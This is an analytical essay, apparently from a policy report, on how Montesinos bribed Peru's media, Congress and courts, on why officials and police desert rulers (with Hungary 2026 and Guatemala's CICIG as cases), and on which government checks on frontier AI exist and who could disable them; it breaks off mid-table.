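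McMillan and Zoido infer the strength of each check from what Montesinos paid to disable it. He wouldn't knowingly have paid more for silence than it was worth to him, so if he spent $3 million a month on television, he must have thought independent television would do Fujimori at least that much harm. By this measure, television was the strongest check on the government.

### Enforcing bargains that no court would uphold

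Peruvian law voids contracts that go against the public interest and makes it a crime to join with others to commit an offence. Montesinos therefore couldn't sue anyone who took his money and did nothing in return. He ran death squads, but their victims were mostly peasants and students. When a subordinate suggested death threats against a television owner, Montesinos called the idea madness. McMillan and Zoido suspect he feared scaring off other people he wanted to deal with.

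Montesinos relied mainly on monthly payments. Anyone who broke the deal would lose all the later payments, which would not be true of someone who had already received a large lump sum. One legislator pledged in writing to stay with Fujimori's party for a five-year term. At $15,000 a month, payments over five years would total $900,000, which gave a legislator who expected to receive them a strong reason to keep voting as promised. Montesinos also haggled, but he often paid more than the least the other side would have accepted, which made the arrangement worth continuing.

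Under the contract with Channel 2, Montesinos paid the channel $500,000 at the start of each month, and the channel gave him a letter of credit for the same amount as security. He was to destroy the letter once the channel had done its part. If the channel broke the agreement, he could keep the letter and use it to get his money back. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1 per cent a day, rising to 5 per cent after a week. In return for the payments, he could review each day's news before broadcast, and the channel needed his written approval for any programme that touched on politics. He held the only copy of the contract, which called him "the Contractor".

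Legislators who switched parties signed a receipt, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party, and a pledge on congressional notepaper to take instructions from whoever held it. No court would have enforced these documents as a contract, but they would have been strong evidence against the legislators who signed them.

The recordings worked in the same way and were harder to deny. A legislator on film couldn't denounce Montesinos without confessing to a crime. Montesinos couldn't release the film without incriminating himself, so he could use it only if the arrangement was collapsing anyway. The tapes could also have destroyed President Fujimori, so he could not safely dismiss Montesinos. With more than 1,600 people in the network, Montesinos probably also needed a record of who had promised what.

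### Why one broadcaster could hold out for more

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so he needed ten more for a bare majority. Montesinos had 69 opposition legislators to choose from, so if one asked for too much, he could go to another. He persuaded twelve to change parties, two more than he needed, so no single defector could threaten the majority. He paid another five to stay in their own parties and inform on their colleagues.

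Judges were also in a weak position, because Montesinos needed only three of the five votes on a Supreme Court panel and had some power to steer sensitive lower-court cases to friendly judges. By 1997, a reform had also moved 73 per cent of the judiciary to provisional posts, from which the government could dismiss them.

He needed every widely watched television channel, because any one of them could broadcast a damaging story. Suppose that control of the news is worth $5 million a month to a ruler and that he has bought four of five channels for $500,000 each. Without the fifth, he gets nothing for his $2 million. The last owner can therefore demand up to $3 million and leave the ruler no worse off than if he had bought no channels. A legislator can't demand so much, because the ruler can buy the same vote from dozens of others.

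McMillan and Zoido also argue that more was at stake with television than with the courts. Citizens can remove a government that breaks the rules, but only if many act together, and each will hold back unless they expect others to join in. When a story is on every television in the country, viewers know that others have seen it too, while someone who reads it in a newspaper may have no idea whether anyone else has.

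McMillan and Zoido propose that controlling the media was valuable to Montesinos on its own and more valuable if he also controlled the judiciary, but that controlling the judiciary was worth nothing to him if the media were free.

The checks also depended on one another. Honest judges who wanted to expose corrupt ones would have struggled to get airtime on captured channels, and a compliant judge helped capture one of those channels, Channel 2. In 1997 its majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, began broadcasting reports on torture by the intelligence service and on Montesinos's tax returns. The government stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship. Because the law barred foreigners from owning a channel, the judge gave control to minority shareholders who did as Montesinos wanted. Ivcher later said that he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months earlier.

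### The tape on Channel N

On 14 September 2000, two opposition congressmen showed a tape at a press conference of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to join Fujimori's side. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the tape from his office. Montesinos warned the television owners, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you," and told them to play the story down.

Montesinos had no such hold over Channel N, a small cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. It showed the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people who couldn't afford the subscription. The channels he had bought then broadcast it too, perhaps because so many people had already seen or heard of it. Kouri said the money was a personal loan. Fujimori threatened to dismiss Montesinos, and Montesinos threatened to use his tapes in return. Within about two months,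 Fujimori had fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

A broadcast does not always have this effect. McMillan and Zoido compare Peru with Ukraine, where President Kuchma waited out the protests that followed the release of recordings from his office. They point out that Fujimori was already weak. The economy had grown by only 1.2 per cent a year since 1998, and an election that many people thought was rigged had set off protests a few months earlier. Peruvians could also see the money change hands, which was harder to deny than an allegation in a newspaper.

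By 2004, about 1,600 people from the network faced criminal charges. Kouri fled to Miami, and a court later sentenced him to six years in prison, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alberto Kouri*. Peru took four years to get Channel 4's owner, José Enrique Crousillat, extradited from Argentina. In its judgment on Fujimori, the Corte Suprema de Justicia de la República (2009) listed 19 former or sitting legislators whom the chief prosecutor had charged over the payments.

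Fujimori first claimed that he had not known what Montesinos was doing. In 2009 he pleaded guilty to wiretapping and bribery and was sentenced to six years in prison, though he argued that the conviction was void (JURIST, *Peru ex-president Fujimori sentenced to 6 years for illegal wiretapping and bribery*, 2009). The case covered payments to 13 congressmen, a television station and a newspaper's editorial board (MercoPress, *Peru's Fujimori gets another 6 years prison now for bribes*, 2009). In 2015 a court sentenced him to another eight years for using state money to manipulate the media, but the Supreme Court later overturned that sentence for lack of evidence, MercoPress reported.

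Montesinos, now 81, is still in prison. In November 2026 a court refused to release him before 2037 (La Prensa Austral, *Confirman que Vladimiro Montesinos, exasesor de Alberto Fujimori, continuará en prisión*, 2026). He has since asked to serve a separate 20-year sentence for a letter-bomb case under house arrest (Chávez Cardoza, *Vladimiro Montesinos*, 2026). These sentences are for killings, not bribery.

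### How well prices measure strength

A high price shows that the buyer expected to gain at least that much, but a low price may only mean that the seller had many competitors. The high prices Montesinos paid broadcasters therefore show that he thought television a serious threat. The lower prices he paid legislators don't show that he thought Congress a minor threat, because he might have been willing to pay millions for a majority if he had had to.

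The sellers' wealth explains part of the difference. A few thousand dollars a month could double a judge's income but would hardly interest the owner of a television channel. However, the channels were deep in debt, and McMillan and Zoido think solvent owners might have cost even more. Wealth also can't easily explain why Channel 4's price rose from $619,000 in October 1998 to $1.5 million a month from November 1999, since its owner and audience were much the same. The Lima court put the new payment above $1.5 million and linked the increase to Fujimori's decision to run for election again.

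The price of a bribe also depends on what else the buyer could do. Judges on provisional contracts were cheap partly because the government could dismiss them, so their bribes are weak evidence of what judges with secure tenure would have cost. The government could also seize a channel, as it did Ivcher's, but his case led to demonstrations in Lima, a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives and a hearing at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. This backlash strengthened the other owners' bargaining position.

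The figures for judges are the least certain. McMillan and Zoido had no payment data for 26 of the judges said to have taken bribes, and they had to guess how often the others received money. Their April 2004 working paper put monthly payments to Supreme Court judges much higher than the published version did. The ranking of judges below legislators could easily be wrong, but television received so much more than either group that such errors would not change its place at the top.

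The most important omission from the bribe records is everyone Montesinos didn't buy. The records list no price for El Comercio, the newspaper that owned Channel N, or for the honest judges and the other 52 opposition legislators. Some may have been too expensive or impossible to bribe. He thought others were harmless, and he dismissed El Comercio because it printed only 80,000 copies. The prices therefore reflect what Montesinos believed about each check, and he was wrong about El Comercio, which brought him down.

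His mistake supports McMillan and Zoido's wider argument. Channel N had few viewers and no power to dismiss or prosecute anyone, but it could show the tape to the public and to people who had those powers before he could stop it. A check that can alert all the others is the most expensive to silence, because the buyer has to silence every body that could raise the alarm. A government institute that tests frontier AI would have some of this power to alert others if it could publish its results without permission. If it could report only to a minister, a network that controlled the minister would not need to bribe the institute.

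## When officials and police desert the ruler

Officials who break the law for a ruler get much of their reward later, and no court will force him to deliver it. Montesinos dealt with this by paying monthly. A ruler who offers a long career or lifelong protection has a harder task, because he must convince officials that he will keep his word once he no longer needs them.

### Why supporters believe a ruler's promises

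In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, the economist Myerson (2008) argues that a ruler's promises become believable when his supporters could jointly remove him for breaking them. Myerson has in mind something like a prince's court, where the chief supporters meet regularly and soon notice if the ruler has cheated one of them. If they would all abandon him for it, he would lose power by cheating any of them.

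In his model, whoever rules an island collects its income. Challengers arrive at random, and the ruler needs captains to fight each one. A captain bears the burden of fighting immediately but is rewarded only if his side wins. Between fights the ruler doesn't need the captains, so he is tempted to keep their share of the income.

In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger comes every five years on average, and each rival has 30 captains. The ruler does best with 30 captains of his own. Each will fight for 2.5 a year, so he pays out 75 and keeps 15. Keeping his word is worth about 100 to him over the time he can expect to rule. If he stops paying and the captains just stay at home when the next challenger comes, he keeps all 90 a year until then, which is worth 360. The captains can foresee this, so none of them would join him. He can raise an army only if a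 cheated captain can rouse the others to bring in a challenger at once and overthrow him, because cheating then earns him nothing.

The ruler also needs his captains to talk to one another. If he deals with each of them separately, so that none knows how he treats the rest, he can't raise any force in this example once his rivals have more than about 12 captains.

Bálint Magyar describes Orbán's political family as having a core of one or two dozen people, who could have served as a court of this kind. Myerson adds that the protection may not extend beyond the group. The ruler can break promises to people the courtiers regard as outsiders without losing the courtiers' trust. Ordinary soldiers and police officers may well be among those outsiders.

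Myerson argues that an established tyrant can spread so much suspicion that nobody dares to organise against him, but that he could not have recruited his first supporters if they had known he would abuse them. This is his answer to the apparent counterexamples of Stalin and Ivan the Terrible, who abused their own courtiers and stayed in power. The model therefore explains how a ruler gains supporters better than how he keeps them, since he can rely on threats instead of promises once he has files on them.

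### Guards who could overthrow the ruler

Forces strong enough to protect a ruler are also strong enough to overthrow him, a problem political scientists call the *guardianship dilemma*. Coups caused more than two-thirds of the extraconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, as McMahon and Slantchev note in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015). Rulers have responded by keeping their armies weak, setting up rival forces, or choosing officers from groups that already do well under the regime.

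McMahon and Slantchev think the dilemma, as people usually state it, overlooks the fact that a general who seizes power also takes over the ruler's enemies. Suppose that his present position is worth half as much to him as ruling would be. A coup would succeed four times in five and cost him a tenth of the prize. If the army can defeat the regime's other enemies two times in three, loyalty is worth 0.33 to him and a coup 0.43, so he rebels. If those enemies are so strong that the army would beat them only one time in four, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so he stays loyal. (The formula is theirs and the numbers are illustrative.)

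In their model, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always keep the army loyal, though sometimes only by leaving it too weak to win. He risks a coup when the generals know more about the threat than he does. If he arms them against a large threat and they can see that it is small, they have both the means and the motive to overthrow him.

Armed forces can also betray a ruler by declining to defend him against a popular uprising, as Paine (2022) points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. Paine adds that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so a threat to the ruler may not threaten them. In Paine's account, a competent army will reliably fight for him only against a radical movement that would sweep away the whole elite. Both versions of the dilemma assume that guards have interests of their own, which machines that replaced the police might not have.

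### A threshold for desertion

An official deciding whether to desert has to guess whether the regime will last. The following formula is an illustration, and nobody has measured its values. In it, *f* is the chance that the regime falls, and the other letters stand for what the official gains or loses in each case.

| | The regime survives | The regime falls |
|---|---|---|
| The official obeys | Gains *G*, the future rents | Loses *P*, the punishment for having obeyed |
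| The official deserts | Loses *D*, the punishment for deserting | Loses *E*, the punishment for past crimes |

If *P* is larger than *E*, obeying is better on average when *f* is below (*G* + *D*) / (*G* + *D* + *P* − *E*). If *P* is not larger than *E*, deserting is never better on average. With *D* = 4 and *P* = 10 for everyone, the thresholds are as follows.

| Official | *G* | *E* | Obeys until the chance of collapse reaches |
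|---|---|---|---|
| Insider with a criminal past | 6 | 8 | 83% |
| The same insider, offered a pardon | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| Police officer outside the rents | 0.5 | 0 | 31% |

The insider is a bound official. If the regime fell, having deserted would save him only 2, because he would still be punished for his past crimes. A pardon raises the saving to 10. The police officer has little to gain from the regime and no crimes to confess, so she deserts first.

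A pardon has this effect only if it is limited to people who desert while the regime is still standing. If officials expect the next government to forgive those who obeyed as well, *P* also falls to zero, and the insider has no reason to risk leaving early.

The threshold also depends on what officials are ordered to do. A police officer who directs traffic for a corrupt government has little to fear from the next one. If *P* is 1 for such work, she keeps doing it until the chance of collapse reaches 82 per cent, but she refuses to shoot at a crowd once the chance passes 31 per cent. A regime can therefore seem to have full control of its police until it orders them to use violence.

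Officials also base their guesses about *f* on one another's behaviour. If enough police officers stay at home, the regime becomes more likely to fall, which may push insiders past their own thresholds. Jean-Baptiste Gallopin, whose research the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation describes in *In Practice*, argues that desertion depends on such expectations and signals within the forces, and warns against treating it mainly as a sign of old grievances. Saylor Academy summarises a survey of forty crises between 1946 and 2014 in which dictators faced mass protests. The survey gives more weight to lasting conditions, finding that regime type and the army's record of human rights abuses largely explained whether soldiers attacked the protesters or deserted the ruler. An army with a bad record has a higher *E*.

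### Hungary in April 2026

On 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party beat Orbán's Fidesz by 53.18 to 38.61 per cent of the party-list vote. Turnout was a record, at almost 80 per cent. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) put Tisza at 141 of the 199 seats, enough to amend the constitution. Orbán conceded that evening.

He had legal means to resist. Madlovics and Magyar list a state of crisis over migration, declared in 2015, and emergencies over the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, under which the government ruled by decree. A constitutional amendment also let it declare an emergency over non-violent protests "aiming at altering the constitutional order" and use the army at home. They think the government could have postponed the election, or annulled it on the ground of foreign interference, as Romania had done with an election of its own. It did neither. The first bill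 that Péter Magyar put before parliament ended the emergency, according to Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*

Madlovics and Magyar argue that Orbán gave up because he could not count on the police and the army to put down the protests that would otherwise have followed. They say these forces had never received a steady share of the spoils, so they had no financial stake in the regime's survival. They contrast Hungary with Russia, Iran and Belarus. Russia's security elite and Iran's Revolutionary Guard had long grown rich under their rulers. In Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko's forces crushed the protests against the stolen 2020 election with mass arrests and torture. In Iran, the authorities killed thousands of people during the 2025–2026 uprising.

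They cite four pieces of evidence that Hungary's forces were unreliable: the 2025 Pride march, two captains who spoke out, a former chief of staff who joined Tisza, and a large bonus.

The government banned the 2025 Pride march in Budapest, but hundreds of thousands of people took part and the police did not break it up. Madlovics and Magyar take this as a sign that the police were unwilling to act. But the government may never have wanted a violent confrontation. Direkt36's *We were deceiving ourselves* (2026), an account of the Fidesz campaign based on nearly twenty anonymous sources, reports that Fidesz hoped the ban would draw Péter Magyar into siding with the marchers, so that it could portray him as a left-wing liberal, but he stayed out of the argument. The ban could serve that purpose whether or not the police enforced it.

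Bence Szabó, a police captain who investigated cybercrime, accused the domestic intelligence agency of working against Tisza. He told the investigative outlet Direkt36 about a police search of two computer specialists connected with the party, whom an anonymous tip had accused of possessing child pornography. Officers found none, but they found messages about a plan to break into Tisza's computer system and possibly bring it down, according to Direkt36's *Detective with inside knowledge of the operation against Tisza Party speaks up*. DW reported that the government did not deny the revelations and called the agency's actions a response to Ukrainian espionage, without saying what the espionage was. On the day the first article appeared, police searched Szabó's home, and the authorities charged him with abuse of office, according to Direkt36's *Planting a spy pen might have been part of the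 covert operation*. The search and the charge are *D* in the formula, and Szabó risked them less than three weeks before the vote.

Captain Szilveszter Pálinkás, who had been the face of the army's recruitment campaign, said in Telex's *Troops see that the defense minister is not up to the task* (2026) that morale had never been so low and that the defense minister had ruined the profession. He had asked to leave the army the previous year, but his superiors refused, citing the state of emergency. He later told Telex that the minister had made him three offers to keep him quiet (*The Defense Minister made me three offers to stop me from*, 2026). The minister replied to the first interview that the army was independent of party politics and that certain people were using it for political ends. According to Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian major*, a brigadier general speaking with the ministry's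 approval rejected all of Pálinkás's criticisms.

Madlovics and Magyar cite Pálinkás as saying that 90 per cent of personnel favoured political change. The number is weaker than it sounds because nobody had surveyed the police or the army. It began as a former policeman's gut feeling about how police officers would vote, and Pálinkás told Telex that he thought it realistic for the army too.

The bonus amounted to six months' pay. According to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán cabinet to pay weapons bonus for military personnel* (2026), 80,000 people in the armed services were to receive it at the end of January, and the only earlier one had come two months before the 2022 election. The defence minister called the new bonus recognition of their service. It raised annual growth in Hungary's average gross earnings that January from 8.3 to 26.3 per cent, according to *Average gross earnings at HUF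 840,600*, a release from the Hungarian statistics office (KSH).

Money an officer has already received adds nothing to *G*, because she keeps it whoever governs. Only the prospect of another bonus would add to it, and judging by past bonuses, the next was four years away. Pálinkás said that soldiers knew exactly why the government was paying them, and that they remembered a 2024 decree that had abolished allowances and overtime pay, costing many of them 150,000 to 200,000 forints (about €390 to €520). If his account is right, the government had treated soldiers much as Myerson's ruler treats people outside the court.

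TEK, the counter-terrorism police, fits this explanation less well. It had higher salaries and better equipment than the ordinary police, and its head had been Orbán's private bodyguard. Scheppele thought it might make trouble for the new government, but Péter Magyar dismissed its head within weeks of taking office, and Scheppele reports no resistance. Perhaps a good salary ties people to a ruler less strongly than a share of illegal income does, or perhaps nobody asked TEK to act.

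### Other reasons why Orbán may have left

No public evidence shows that Orbán ordered the police or the army to keep him in power, or that anyone refused. The claim about their loyalty is therefore about what they would have done if he had, and several other explanations also fit the facts.

The simplest is that he lost by almost 15 percentage points. An official who might have helped to hide a narrow defeat could see that this one was too large to hide. In the formula, such a margin puts *f* above nearly everyone's threshold, including the insider's, so we can learn little from the result about how loyal the police would have been after a close vote.

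Orbán may also have expected to come back. A source close to him told Direkt36 that in the summer of 2025 he had imagined losing the 2026 election, watching the football World Cup, and finding the political mood in his favour again by that autumn. He did not expect Tisza to win the two-thirds majority that would let it dismantle his system. His party's communications director called it "nonsense" that Orbán had imagined nothing worse than a short time out of power. But if the story is true, Orbán expected conceding to do him much less harm than it did, so he had less reason to test anyone's loyalty.

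Hungary's EU membership limited Orbán in several ways. As a member of the European Parliament, Péter Magyar had immunity, which the Parliament refused to lift when Hungarian police opened a case against him for throwing a man's phone into the Danube. Bálint Madlovics and Bálint Magyar think the case could eventually have kept him out of the election. They also say that the loss of EU funds after 2022 left less money for local business people who had subcontracted for the oligarchs, and that some of them began to support the opposition. Végh, in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, argues that repression would have been especially damaging in an open economy that depends on foreign investment. She also thinks the regime relied on elections for an appearance of legitimacy, which open fraud would have destroyed. Economic stagnation had already weakened its support.

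In *Beating Orbán from the Inside*, Zimelis gives most of the credit to the challenger's past. Péter Magyar belonged to Fidesz from 2002 to 2024, held posts in government-linked institutions, and had been married to Orbán's justice minister. He knew the system's weak points and could appeal to Fidesz voters. Tisza also recruited Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, the former chief of staff, showing officers that they could have a future under the new government. If Paine's argument is right, the armed forces would have had little reason to fight such a party.

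These explanations mostly complement each other. A bad economy and a credible challenger made the defeat large, the EU made the consequences of resisting it worse, and police and soldiers had little reason to accept those consequences. The comparison with Russia, Belarus and Iran can't show how much the lack of spoils contributed, because those countries also differ from Hungary in being outside the EU. Hungary shows at most that control of prosecutors, courts and most of the media did not save a ruler who had clearly lost an election.

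The insiders' behaviour after the vote fits the formula better. Direkt36's sources say that two days after the defeat, the Fidesz party director warned candidates that they could face investigations and urged them to delete sensitive information from their devices. He did not answer Direkt36's questions. Scheppele reports that many state employees, including some in the security services, wrote to Péter Magyar's team to pledge their loyalty. She also reports that their superiors ordered documents shredded, but copies leaked from one ministry after another.

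The president and the judges of the Constitutional Court, who had long fixed terms that did not depend on who won the election, refused to resign. Gizińska reports in *Magyar's first 100 days in office* that in July parliament amended the constitution to end the president's term and restore an age limit of 70 for the judges, which removed four of the fifteen. Critics objected that a future majority could use the same method against honest officials.

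### Prosecutors whom the ruler cannot dismiss

Hungarian insiders had little to fear from prosecutors until the government changed. A prosecutor the ruler did not control could threaten insiders while the ruler was still in power. Orbán's government stayed out of the European Public Prosecutor's Office, an EU body that investigates fraud against EU funds, but the new government has joined it.

The formula suggests that such a prosecutor achieves little without also offering leniency. Suppose an outside prosecutor has a 50 per cent chance of convicting the insider from the first example even if the regime survives. The insider's expected gain from obeying falls from 6 to 1, but deserting also becomes worse, because the same prosecutor may convict him of his past crimes. His threshold therefore barely moves, from 83 to 82 per cent. If the prosecutor promises not to charge him in return for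 his testimony, the threshold drops to 33 per cent.

Guatemala tried this combination. In 2006 its government agreed with the United Nations to set up the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG), which began work the following year. The UN secretary-general appointed its head, and foreign donors funded it. CICIG could investigate but not prosecute alone, so it worked with Guatemalan prosecutors and brought its cases before Guatemalan judges. It also pressed for legal changes that made it easier to reduce the sentences of criminals who testified against their superiors.

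In April 2015, CICIG and the public prosecutor's office exposed a network of officials who took bribes from importers in return for lower customs duties. They built much of the case on wiretaps. Vice-President Roxana Baldetti resigned in May, after large protests. In September, Congress stripped President Otto Pérez Molina of his immunity, and he resigned too. Baldetti's private secretary, whom investigators had named as a leader of the network, fled, gave himself up, and became a witness against her and Pérez Molina. Both denied the charges. In December 2022, a court sentenced each to 16 years in prison for customs fraud and illicit association.

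By its own count, CICIG helped identify about 70 criminal networks and win more than 400 convictions over twelve years. Its investigators did not depend on the president for their careers, and he could not easily collect compromising material on them. But the commission needed the government's consent to renew its mandate every two years.

Pérez Molina's elected successor, Jimmy Morales, used that weakness. In August 2017, CICIG and the attorney general asked for his immunity to be lifted so they could investigate his campaign financing. Two days later he ordered the commission's head, Iván Velásquez, to leave the country, but the Constitutional Court blocked the order. In 2018 Morales announced he would not renew the commission's mandate, and the government refused to let Velásquez back in after a trip abroad. CICIG closed in September 2019. Morales denied wrongdoing and accused the commission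 of exceeding its powers and violating Guatemala's sovereignty. A court had acquitted his brother and son in a separate fraud case a few weeks before the closure.

The Guatemalans who had worked with CICIG then lost their protection. In 2021 the attorney general dismissed Juan Francisco Sandoval, who led the special prosecution unit that had been CICIG's main partner, and he fled the country. Dozens of other prosecutors and judges later went into exile. An official considering testifying must therefore consider how long the outside prosecutor will stay, because the official may be punished for deserting after the foreigners leave. The European Public Prosecutor's Office is more secure because its powers come from EU law rather than a mandate that one president can let lapse. But it deals mainly with crimes involving EU money, and it needs national courts to convict anyone.

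### Leniency for the first to talk

A prosecutor can pressure members of a group to confess quickly by offering leniency only to the first who does, because each member has to worry that another will confess sooner. If the offer is open to everyone and has no deadline, they can all wait to see whether the regime falls.

The best evidence comes from price-fixing cartels, which resemble corrupt networks in that every member can incriminate the rest. In 1993 the United States began guaranteeing immunity from criminal prosecution to the first company to report a cartel, provided no investigation had begun. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller 2009) found that the number of cartels discovered rose at first and then fell below its earlier level. This fits a policy that first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. The fall could also mean that cartels had become better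 at hiding, since nobody can count the ones that remain secret.

The economist Kaushik Basu proposed in 2011 that paying a bribe should be legal when an official demands it for something the citizen is already entitled to, such as a tax refund. The official would still face punishment, so the citizen could pay, report the official and get the bribe back. *Letting the Briber Go Free* (Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2014) tested the idea in a laboratory experiment in India. Immunity for bribe-givers could reduce corrupt demands considerably, but the effect weakened when they gained little money from reporting or when officials could retaliate.

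A citizen who has to pay a bribe to get her own tax refund is a victim and has every reason to complain. When Montesinos bribed legislators, both sides got something they wanted. Leniency for the person who pays can even help him enforce that kind of deal, because if he can report the official without risk to himself, he can threaten to do so unless the official delivers. In a mafia state, it would be more useful to offer leniency to the official, whose testimony can implicate the people above him.

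Witnesses trying to avoid prison may also tell prosecutors what they want to hear, so their testimony needs support from documents or recordings. A judge who confesses in exchange for leniency may go free if the prosecutor is independent, but a prosecutor who serves the ruler can use her confession against her.

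## Which government checks on frontier AI exist, and who could disable them

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires developers to have frontier models tested before release. The Commerce Department tests models when developers agree. It can also restrict models through export controls. It did this in June to Anthropic, a leading developer, which then withdrew its two newest models. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the European Union can order a model off its market. How easily a small group could disable these checks depends largely on who appoints and dismisses the officials who run them.

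### Testing at the Commerce Department

The federal testers work in a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks under its new name, including making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. None of the listed tasks gives the centre power to demand a model or block a release.

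Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the centre in May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). In June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Two members of Congress noted in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this review is also voluntary.

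The centre has little protection against a hostile minister. Congress has never written the centre's duties into law, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so the administration can change them without a congressional vote. The department hired and fired one director within days in April. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director has been acting head since.

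The centre is also short of money. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the centre is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each employee cost $250,000 including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The think tank IFP estimated that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year and a well-equipped one $84 million. At the end of September, NIST (2026) said that neither the team that assesses frontier models nor the one that manages agreements with developers was hiring.

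In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The move would leave fewer people between a test result and the president's closest aides, but it is not evidence of corruption, since presidents may direct executive staff.

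The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The White House cyber office later refused to release key documents about the voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests have stopped too, or what any recent tests found.

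### Export controls and government contracts

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which foreign buyers may get advanced AI chips. The president appoints the under secretary who heads it, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss that person. Its several hundred staff handle everything from chips to machine tools. The department was still changing the chip rules in November, when it issued one to close a loophole (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). Licence files are generally confidential, so outsiders would struggle to notice if officials approved a sale they should have refused.

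Before June 2026, nobody was known to have used these powers against a particular frontier model. On 12 June, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable's use in cyberattacks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

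The department lifted the controls 18 days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had been working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

The June order is the strongest check that any US official has used on a frontier developer, and the department sent it without a judge's involvement. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the usual rules for court review of federal agencies, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. The department can therefore act quickly against a dangerous model, but it can also easily abuse this power. The public would have had no reason to expect the order if the department had never sent it.

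Government contracts are a weaker check. A department can refuse to buy a model or attach conditions to its use, but the developer may still sell it elsewhere. Losing bidders can protest, which would expose some abuses, though classified contracts are harder to track. In June, Trump replaced a Biden-era directive on national-security uses of AI that had centred on civil rights and privacy safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon has since renamed its AI office, and that experts have urged the office to publish as much as it used to.

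Jay Clayton now holds several of these federal responsibilities. He is director of national intelligence and coordinates the administration's AI policy. In November the administration also chose him to run the White House cyber office until the Senate acts on a permanent nominee, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If CAISSI's officials still report partly to that office, he would oversee both the testers and the intelligence agencies that might contradict them.

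### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if it threatens lives. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator.

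In both states an elected attorney general brings the cases. Neither the president nor the governor can dismiss the attorney general, which makes state enforcement the main US check on frontier AI outside the president's chain of command. But the laws provide only for fines and do not let officials order a model off the market. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with billions in revenue could treat as a cost of doing business. The laws are useful mainly because they make companies disclose information that other governments, journalists and competitors can use.

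If California stopped enforcing its law, anyone could still see that a developer had not published a safety framework. An unreported incident would be much harder to spot, because outsiders wouldn't know there was anything to report.

### The European Union, Britain and China

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act against general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office does this work. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom work on things other than frontier safety. The Commission appoints the office's head, and developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

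An American network could not simply replace these officials. It would have to bribe or pressure them from outside, perhaps by having Washington threaten tariffs. The Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but it can't easily stop a company from using the model in its own California offices.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with their developers' agreement and has no power to block them. It is part of a government department, so a minister controls its budget. But it publishes research, which makes it a useful source of warnings that US officials cannot suppress.

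China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public, and the Cyberspace Administration of China can have a service suspended. Because the agency is also an office of the Communist Party's leadership, it can restrain companies on the leaders' behalf but is unlikely to act against the leaders themselves.

| Check | Who can remove the people in charge | Power to stop a developer | What outsiders would see if officials did not use it |
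|---|---|---|---|
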